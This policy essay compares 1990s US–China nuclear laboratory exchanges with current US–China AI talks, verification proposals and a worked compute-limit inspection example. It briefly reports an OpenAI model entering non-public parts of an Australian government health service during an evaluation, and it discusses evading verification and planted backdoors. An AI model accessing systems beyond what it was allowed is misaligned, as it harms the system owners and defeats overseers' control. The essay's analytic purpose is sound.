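Admiral David Jeremiah led a panel of six outside experts who reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. The panel included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel asked for a separate study of contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It wrote that the value of these contacts for dealing with safety, control of weapons and proliferation "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets".

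The Cox committee had also called for a study of the risks and benefits, but the exchanges had already stopped. In June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the intelligence assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm". Hecker says the government, and especially Congress, ignored the panel's advice about contacts.

### Two conditions for starting again

By late 2003 relations between Washington and Beijing had improved, and Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote to General Qian that his agency was willing to resume cooperation. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker in Beijing that he also wanted to resume but that the letter was not enough. Qian required a new one stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

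Brooks supported resumption and tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get such a letter approved. Other officials in the Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial", because after the Cox Report they did not believe the United States could have gained from the exchanges. Cox was by then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and still well regarded among Republicans. Brooks finally told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

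The wording affected Qian and Hu personally. Chinese media had widely reported the American accusations, and many Chinese believed them. Scientists who had spent their lives secretly building the country's weapons heard, sometimes from their own friends and families, that they had copied them. The government tried to restore their reputations with a well-publicized awards ceremony, probably the one Di Capua mentions, in September 1999, at which China's leaders honored 23 scientists from the nuclear, missile and satellite programs.

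The Obama administration would not sign either, although Obama had said during his 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges. In 2014 Hui Zhang proposed restarting them with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), but this did not happen.

Neither condition would have required the United States to spend money or reveal secrets. Washington could not meet them because the laboratories belonged to the government. A statement about their past work was therefore government policy, and it would have contradicted a report by Congress. State ownership caused the same difficulty in China, where Hu could not resume cooperation without Qian's consent. Yang Fujia's separation of science from official business had broken down. Hu told Hecker that officials would play a key part in any future cooperation,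 and Chinese participants had instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

### The channels that stayed open

China's weapons scientists worked with Russia as well as the United States. A group from VNIITF went to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind used in weapons research, and that July the academy's president visited Russia at Viktor Mikhailov's invitation. The academy also worked with Russian institutes on explosive pulsed power, the subject of the first joint experiments between Los Alamos and VNIIEF. In June 2020 the academy's president sent medical supplies to the Russian weapons cities, with a letter about the academy's long and continuing cooperation with them.

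Hecker pieced together this history of Russian–Chinese cooperation from Russian publications and remarks by colleagues in both countries, so its full extent is unknown. He found a great deal of joint science relevant to nuclear weapons, which Washington had kept off the agenda of the American program, and very little work on the security of nuclear material, the subject Americans cared about most. Breaking off the American program therefore did not isolate Chinese weapon designers from foreign expertise.

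Civilian cooperation between the United States and China also recovered. A 1997 agreement between the Energy Department and China's State Planning Commission on peaceful uses of nuclear technology gave it a legal basis that the weapons laboratories' program lacked. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer 2011) describes a second demonstration of nuclear security in Beijing in 2005 and new protection for radioactive sources near the 2008 Olympic venues. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training center in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that some of these improvements reached the academy's sites through the Institute of Atomic Energy, but Americans could no longer visit those sites to check.

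University contacts hardly stopped. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had written a history of China's bomb, kept his access to the academy's specialists. After Hecker retired from Los Alamos and joined Stanford in 2005, he organized nearly two decades of meetings on nuclear terrorism, North Korea's weapons and related subjects, with money from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Many of the Chinese participants came from the academy's institute in Beijing. Some of the people involved had also taken part in the laboratory exchanges, but professors did not need a letter from the Energy Department to meet. Hecker writes that these meetings resembled what he had first hoped to achieve between the laboratories.

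After 2013 China severely restricted its participants' foreign travel, so nearly all of the workshops took place in Beijing. The workshops produced analysis and discussion, but participants could not use them to install a detector at a weapons site.

### The security case against the contacts

China obtained American warhead secrets, as defenders of the laboratory contacts mostly accept. The intelligence agencies could not determine how much came from spying and how much from conversations with scientists, so nobody can rule out the critics' claim that some of the contacts helped. The 1990s program has a good defense against the most serious charge, because the W88 document reached the CIA in 1995, before the first workshop. The looser contacts of the 1980s are harder to clear of suspicion because, according to the intelligence assessment, China had begun an ambitious effort to collect American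 nuclear technology by the late 1970s, about when its delegations started visiting the laboratories.

The laboratories' own security was also poor. In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", and Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration.

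One part of Hecker's history strengthens the critics' case, though he did not intend it to. He argues that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in "the 'how' rather than the 'what'": how Americans ran a laboratory, trained young scientists and checked computer codes against experiments. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with its own graduate school and large research machines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technology for maintaining warheads without testing. He offers this as evidence that China's success did not come simply from theft. But a critic could reply that knowing how to run a good weapons laboratory is more valuable than a blueprint, and that classification officers cannot stop visitors from acquiring that knowledge.

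*Containment Breach*, a report released in December 2025 by the House Select Committee on China and the House intelligence committee, raises the same concern. Investigators counted about 4,350 research papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About half had partners in what the select committee calls China's defense research and industrial base, including some at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. In one case, a professor at Stanford and its federally funded accelerator laboratory also held a post at a subsidiary of the academy. The investigators found nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals working at or visiting the national laboratories, and said the department did not check what happened to a research grant after awarding it.

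According to the committee, several department executives argued that Chinese researchers who saw how advanced the laboratories were would go home and tell their colleagues to give up competing. The committee calls this argument "stunningly naïve", and the academy's history since 1994 supports that judgment, because Chinese scientists who saw American laboratories went home and built similar ones.

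The paper count is weaker evidence of harm. The committee's definition of the defense base covers any university that China's defense science agency helps to administer, so the total includes much ordinary published research. A joint paper also shows only that people worked together, and its results are public. Hecker thinks *Containment Breach* "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report" and fails to recognize that China has already caught up in many fields. He would protect the technologies in which the United States still leads and otherwise try to advance faster than China.

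Most of what the committee describes is open research with little supervision. In the program that ended in 1999, by contrast, officials approved every subject, counterintelligence officers questioned the travelers, and most topics were ones in which the United States wanted China to improve. A Chinese scientist who learns how to detect a missing container of plutonium learns very little about designing a warhead. The security case is persuasive against the physics that Hecker and the academy wanted to add, particularly while China was still testing, but it is much weaker against the safeguards work. When the program ended, the United States lost that work and one of its few ways to see into China's weapons laboratories.

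## How American and Chinese AI developers and governments talk now

American and Chinese officials have held at least two meetings on the risks of AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The governments have named only diplomats, White House staff and trade negotiators as participants. Neither government has announced a place for any laboratory or AI company in the official talks, and the companies that build the leading models have no known regular channel of their own. Most technical discussion between the two countries takes place among academics and former officials.

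### The official talks

| Date and place | Who led the talks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | White House and State Department technology officials; China's Foreign Ministry | No agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | A promise to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
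| September 2026, New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | A first round on AI, held within trade talks |
| September 2026, Washington | Presidents Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Presidents Trump and Xi | "Minimum guardrails", which they did not define |

Later in 2024 both governments indicated that a second round of the Geneva talks was likely, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. The second round never took place. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to staffing: generalists from the White House and the State Department ran the American side, with no agency behind them that could test a model or decide what to do about one, and the channel did not survive the change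 of president. Staffing is only part of the explanation, because the Trump administration could have sent different people but went sixteen months without agreeing to meet at all.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. In June, Asia Society noted that Washington had still not issued a matching announcement. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen weeks.

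The first round of AI talks took place during trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent, He Lifeng and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists an expiring tariff truce first on the agenda, followed by China's supply of rare-earth magnets. Bessent had said beforehand that he was open to discussing "shared risks". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he expected to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during these talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry did not describe what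 they discussed.

Xi came to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange in November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's state news agency, however, continued to call it a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

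On 10 November Bessent gave the most specific account so far of the dialogue's purpose. He said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to the weapons laboratories' work than anything else either government has proposed. However, this was an American expectation, and China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed such an exchange.

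Nine days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and then said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account mentions no session of the dialogue, and two days before the meeting neither government had announced a separate date for one, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange went beyond the presidents' own conversation. They may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

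Trump's commitment to the dialogue is hard to judge. In late September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Neither statement rules out exchanging test methods or warnings, which would not require either country to accept a limit on its models.

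### The incident channel

The most concrete result of the September summit was a direct line for each government to warn the other about a serious AI incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the line and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Bessent had made the line a priority in New York.

Neither government has explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what one side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that this had not changed, and that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. Christopher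 LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cites, thinks that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A recent case shows why a definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers, and officials in Washington might not have known about it. The September agreement, as published, leaves unclear whether the United States would have had to send a warning, or how soon.

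Even a well-defined channel can fail if one side does not answer. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI policy, recalls that the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also recalls that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

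### Trade negotiators in charge

Bessent leads the American side because Trump had already put him in charge of trade talks with China. This gives the dialogue a senior official with access to the president, which the Geneva channel lacked. But the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that will want to take part.

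Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who can regulate or negotiate are not the ones who know how to test a frontier model. The American and Soviet governments closed a similar gap in 1987 by sending weapons specialists to Geneva to help the diplomats. Nothing published about the AI dialogue shows that either government has done the same.

Having trade negotiators handle safety also mixes it with the subjects most likely to derail it. Before the September meeting, Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* asked whether the talks would turn into an argument about export controls and the copying of American models. Kimmel wanted export controls left to the existing economic channels, partly to keep them out of the safety talks. The governments have instead given safety and export controls to the same negotiators, so a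 dispute over chips could stall an exchange about test methods. The arrangement also offers some protection, because both presidents want the trade talks to continue. The two sides have kept talking so far, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier.

### Experts outside government

Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. One of the oldest is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It covers AI and national security, especially the danger that AI could escalate an unintended crisis. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained the talks, and that participants can explore a subject before their governments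 have settled on a position.

The influence of such talks is difficult to trace. Just before the May 2026 summit Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety
- joint or parallel exercises in which each side works through an AI emergency
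- talks on terminology and on how to describe risks
- a way to communicate about AI incidents

Four months later, the presidents agreed to the last of these. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had also asked for incident reporting, and the American government had its own reasons for wanting it. Experts had probably made the idea familiar by the time officials needed something to announce, and organizers of unofficial talks usually claim little more than that.

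The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather senior computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who try to agree on a public statement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people who made it. In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during that visit.

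These statements show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on a description of the dangers. They do not bind any government or company, and they do not specify how a tester would establish that a model had crossed a line. The signatories, as a group, also lack access to the models that matter most.

Former officials expect less from a government dialogue than experts outside government do. Kimmel asked seven Americans who had taken part in official talks with China, and six experts from the unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is very small and came mostly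 from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap is believable because the former officials had watched earlier agreements fail. These included a 2015 promise not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, which neither side could enforce.

### What keeps the companies apart

Executives in both countries have begun to sound alike in public. A commentary from Tsinghua University's security center, CISS, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence of a growing consensus on preparing for AGI. Some American executives have also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each case the companies were addressing governments or the public, and none had to exchange anything with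 a foreign competitor. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, was at the Beijing and Washington summits, but Nvidia's main business with China is selling it chips.

American competition law is one reason for caution. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The suit concerns four American companies and does not involve China. Still, lawyers who have to defend the companies' public remarks in court are unlikely to recommend private talks with DeepSeek about when to release a model.

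The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense if they had different kinds of work in mind. Companies that agree to delay a product look much more like a cartel than companies that share methods for testing whether a model will help someone make a pathogen.

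Export controls raise a different problem because they can restrict knowledge and access as well as hardware. The best-known rules cover chips. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In 2026 the Commerce Department also used its export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it was concerned that foreign adversaries could get around the model's safeguards, according to Asia Society. While that order was in force, Anthropic could not legally have let a visiting Chinese researcher test the model, even to look for dangerous behavior that both countries wanted to prevent.

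American developers also suspect their Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another developer's model's answers to a very large number of questions. The new model can gain much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Kimmel lists distillation among the main complaints of American critics who oppose talks with China.

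Suspicion of copying makes safety information harder to share. A company that explains how it catches dangerous requests has to describe what its monitoring looks for, and a competitor could use that description to disguise a distillation campaign. The results of a safety test can also be commercially sensitive. If a company reports that an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network, its competitors learn roughly how good the model is at programming. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with small technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. That would avoid much of the problem, though the companies would have to work out which facts are harmless.

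Chinese developers have their own reasons to hold back. In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". A Chinese company that joined those calls would contradict its own government. Cai was open to exchanging model-evaluation methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules the United States had written alone. An American company's invitation to adopt its testing standards could easily look like a request to accept such rules.

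### The nearest things to state AI laboratories

Private companies build the leading models, but several public institutions test models, study them or supply the computers for that research. These institutions would be the most likely partners if the two governments wanted their scientists to work together.

The American government's main center for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society calls it the government's largest pool of AI testing expertise and thinks any serious exchange with China would have to include it. Its staff could bring test methods and experience applying them to models from competing companies. Unlike American seismologists, who never had such access to Soviet bombs, they can also study Chinese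 models without asking permission when the developers release the weights.

However, CAISI has no power over companies, which work with it voluntarily, and its position in Washington is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. CAISI also assesses how capable Chinese models are, and those assessments sometimes become political, so Chinese scientists might find it an awkward host.

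The Energy Department has a closer connection to the nuclear precedent. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research using AI, the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has also been testing Anthropic's models since April 2024. It works with the national laboratories in a Top Secret setting to check whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic then developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

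Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties. China's safety framework lists the same dangers. The nuclear part would need unusual care, because testers must know the right answer to judge whether a model's answer is useful. The classifiers are encouraging because the government and Anthropic found a version of their method that they could give to companies without clearances, though sharing it with a Chinese institute would be much harder. The department would also have to answer the congressional investigators who attacked its research ties with China in 2025.

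A third American program would be harder to open to foreigners. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Models that score high enough count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The benchmark is classified because the threshold might reveal what American cyber operators can do. American officials therefore could not tell their Chinese counterparts which models they consider dangerous, or compare thresholds with them, unless they first declassified part of the benchmark.

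The closest match on the Chinese side is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Unlike CAISI, it trains its own large models as well as testing them. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Its researchers could contribute test results on Chinese models and practical knowledge from building them. The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that takes part in international discussions of AI safety.

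The Shanghai laboratory does not, however, speak for the Chinese state. Asia Society lists eight government and military bodies with a stake in AI policy, from the internet regulator to the People's Liberation Army, and finds that Beijing has not clearly put anyone in charge of evaluating frontier risks. The laboratory's scientists are competent, but an American visitor could not be sure which ministry had to approve further cooperation.

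Private ownership of AI secrets would also complicate cooperation. When Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 began working together, each government owned its laboratory and the knowledge it was protecting. Much of what CAISI and the Energy Department know about the best American models comes from private developers who give them access voluntarily. Both would presumably need those companies' consent before sharing that knowledge with anyone in Shanghai, and a company that feared for its secrets could withdraw access.

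## What a joint technical experiment on AI could consist of

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow, or "pace", automated AI development. They wrote in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. Several groups have suggested possible tools and ways the United States and China could work on them together. Their proposals range from testing power meters to merging two leading AI companies.

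### Joint work on verification

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by a hardware engineering firm, names the Joint Verification Experiment and Project Vela as its models. Vela was the American research program for checking that the Soviet Union kept to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Amodo wants developers to be able to prove claims such as these:

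- A group of chips is only running finished models and is not training new ones.
- The model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed safety tests.
- A training run is using the code and data that the two sides agreed on.

Amodo is building a pilot system that records the traffic between chips and repeats some of their calculations. Amodo makes this kind of equipment, so it benefits from demand for it. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

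The American think tank IFP describes four methods. Meters can record how much power a data center draws, which gives a rough idea of what its chips are doing. Chips can contain secure components that report what code the chips are running. Inspectors can rerun a small random sample of the work, as in a tax audit. A trusted AI system can read the secret records, report only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This is an information barrier in software. None of the four is ready for use, and by IFP's count barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

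To speed up the work, IFP proposes a contest. Each team, which could be a government AI institute or a company, would receive a small cluster of chips drawing less than a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, for example to run models without training any, and then try to cheat. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved that another team had broken one.

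Most of this resembles Vela more than the 1988 experiment, because Americans would do it by themselves. IFP wants the United States and China to discuss which verification methods each would accept, but it would give the development work to an American consortium. It concedes that foreign governments may trust the results less for that reason, and that ideally several governments would take part or at least observe, but it still puts speed first. This choice may make the technology harder for China to evaluate. The Americans could judge the Russian warhead instrument because they had helped develop it, but Chinese inspectors would have no such knowledge of a finished American meter.

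Baker recommends starting with a limited system and extending it, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

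Chinese experts may want to go more slowly. Tsinghua CISS sees "significant practical constraints" on concrete cooperation, and counts verification among the difficulties.

### Sharing safety techniques

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent accidents and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

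RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) applies this precedent to AI and draws two lessons from it. First, sharing was easier between American and Soviet experts because they already knew each other. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, and cooperating with them on nuclear weapon locks was harder even where circumstances favored it. Second, American officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness.

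The comparison is weakest on a technical point. A lock on a warhead doesn't increase the warhead's yield, but a technique for making an AI model safer can also make it more capable. RAND gives three examples:

- Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, and can use the same method to make a model follow any set of values, including a government's ideology.
- A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also serve as training material for cyberattacks.
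- Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. These would help Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips.

RAND prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where Americans might also learn something. All three of China's existing AI regulations require some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials have practical experience with it.

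Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. The argument is reasonable for techniques that improve a model, but it is much weaker for a power meter or a method of rerunning calculations, since neither improves a model.

### A joint laboratory and a science center

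*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. It suggests OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models.

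Proponents of a joint AI laboratory argue that disarmament makes less sense for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines and economic growth. Sharing a model is easy because copying it costs almost nothing, but a country that promised to share its best model could secretly keep a better one. If the joint laboratory always stayed ahead of everyone else, both countries would know they had the best model.

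The proposal does not remove the problem of secret models. Either government could run a hidden project alongside the joint laboratory, starting with everything its own researchers had learned there. To rule this out, each would need to know what the other's chips were doing, so the verification methods would have to come first. The equal split would also be hard to get through Congress. IFP, which wants to increase the US advantage, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. The nuclear precedent does not support a merger either, since Los Alamos and VNIIEF never designed a weapon together in twenty years of joint work.

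If governments banned some kinds of AI research, they would also have to decide what should happen to the researchers. A draft treaty to stop work toward superhuman AI, published on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, refers in a note to the International Science and Technology Center, which paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The treaty's article on checking the ban relies on surveillance instead, and none of the mechanisms it lists pays researchers to do other work. An international agency could interview people who had worked on forbidden subjects, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

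A science center for AI could be much smaller than the one in Moscow. The draft quotes David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Paying 150 researchers a million dollars each would cost $150 million a year. But leading AI researchers are already rich, unlike the physicists the Moscow center recruited, so a center could probably recruit them only after a ban had closed their laboratories.

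### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety research by the risks of rivals working on them together. The risks they consider are that the work would advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgment |
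|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computation a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security systems, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government or company bends the standard to its own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build dangerous systems | More challenging |
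| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal how to get the best performance out of a model, or what they know about national defenses | More challenging |

Verification is a good candidate for a joint experiment because inspectors only have to confirm what the developer has already declared and don't need to discover anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden backdoors, they suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

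Sharing evaluation methods with a rival could improve the rival's models, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

The paper's risk judgments are not based on scores and don't account for the benefits of cooperation. None of its 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese team might have different concerns. For instance, Beijing might worry more about data center inspections than about shared test methods.

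Bessent expects the official dialogue to include an exchange on testing advanced models, which falls in one of the two harder areas of the ranking. But the governments could begin with safer subjects in that area, such as how to tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

### An illustration with two clusters

Nobody has proposed the following experiment in this form. It adapts the 1988 procedure to the simplest rule in AI proposals, a limit on the computation used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such limits, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

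Training computation is easy to estimate for a language model that learns by predicting text:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

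Suppose the two sides agree on a mock limit of 10^23 operations, and each sets up a cluster of 500 chips. One side then hosts a team of visitors from the other.

1. The visitors count the chips and install a power meter on the cable that supplies them.
2. The host runs a public program for an hour. The visitors know how many operations it takes, so they learn how the cluster's power draw relates to its work.
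3. The host writes down N and D and gives the visitors the figures in a sealed envelope. It then trains a model for five days.
4. The visitors estimate C from the meter readings alone.
5. They open the envelope, compare their estimate with the host's figures, and rerun random parts of the training to confirm that the figures are true.
6. The two sides change places.

If the host trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, the true training compute is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) = 8.64 × 10^22 operations, or 86 percent of the limit.

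The visitors don't know this yet. They know that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and the meter shows that the run lasted 432,000 seconds. At full speed, 500 chips would have performed 500 × 10^15 × 432,000 = 2.16 × 10^23 operations. Chips never work at full speed during training, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. The visitors have to estimate the fraction of full speed, called utilization, from the power draw. The true figure in this example is 40 percent.

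| Visitors' estimate of utilization | Estimated operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 6.5 × 10^22 | 65 percent |
| 40 percent (true value) | 8.6 × 10^22 | 86 percent |
| 50 percent | 10.8 × 10^22 | 108 percent |

If the visitors overestimate utilization by seven percentage points, they will accuse the host of a violation it did not commit. American analysts made the same kind of mistake when they applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. It could easily happen again. Because of American export controls, the Chinese cluster might use different chips, and the relationship between power and work that the Americans had learned on Nvidia hardware might not hold for them. The visitors could also be off by a factor of two if they assumed the wrong arithmetic format, since many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit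 ones. The hour of calibration in step 2 is meant to catch such errors, but it works only if the real job resembles the public program.

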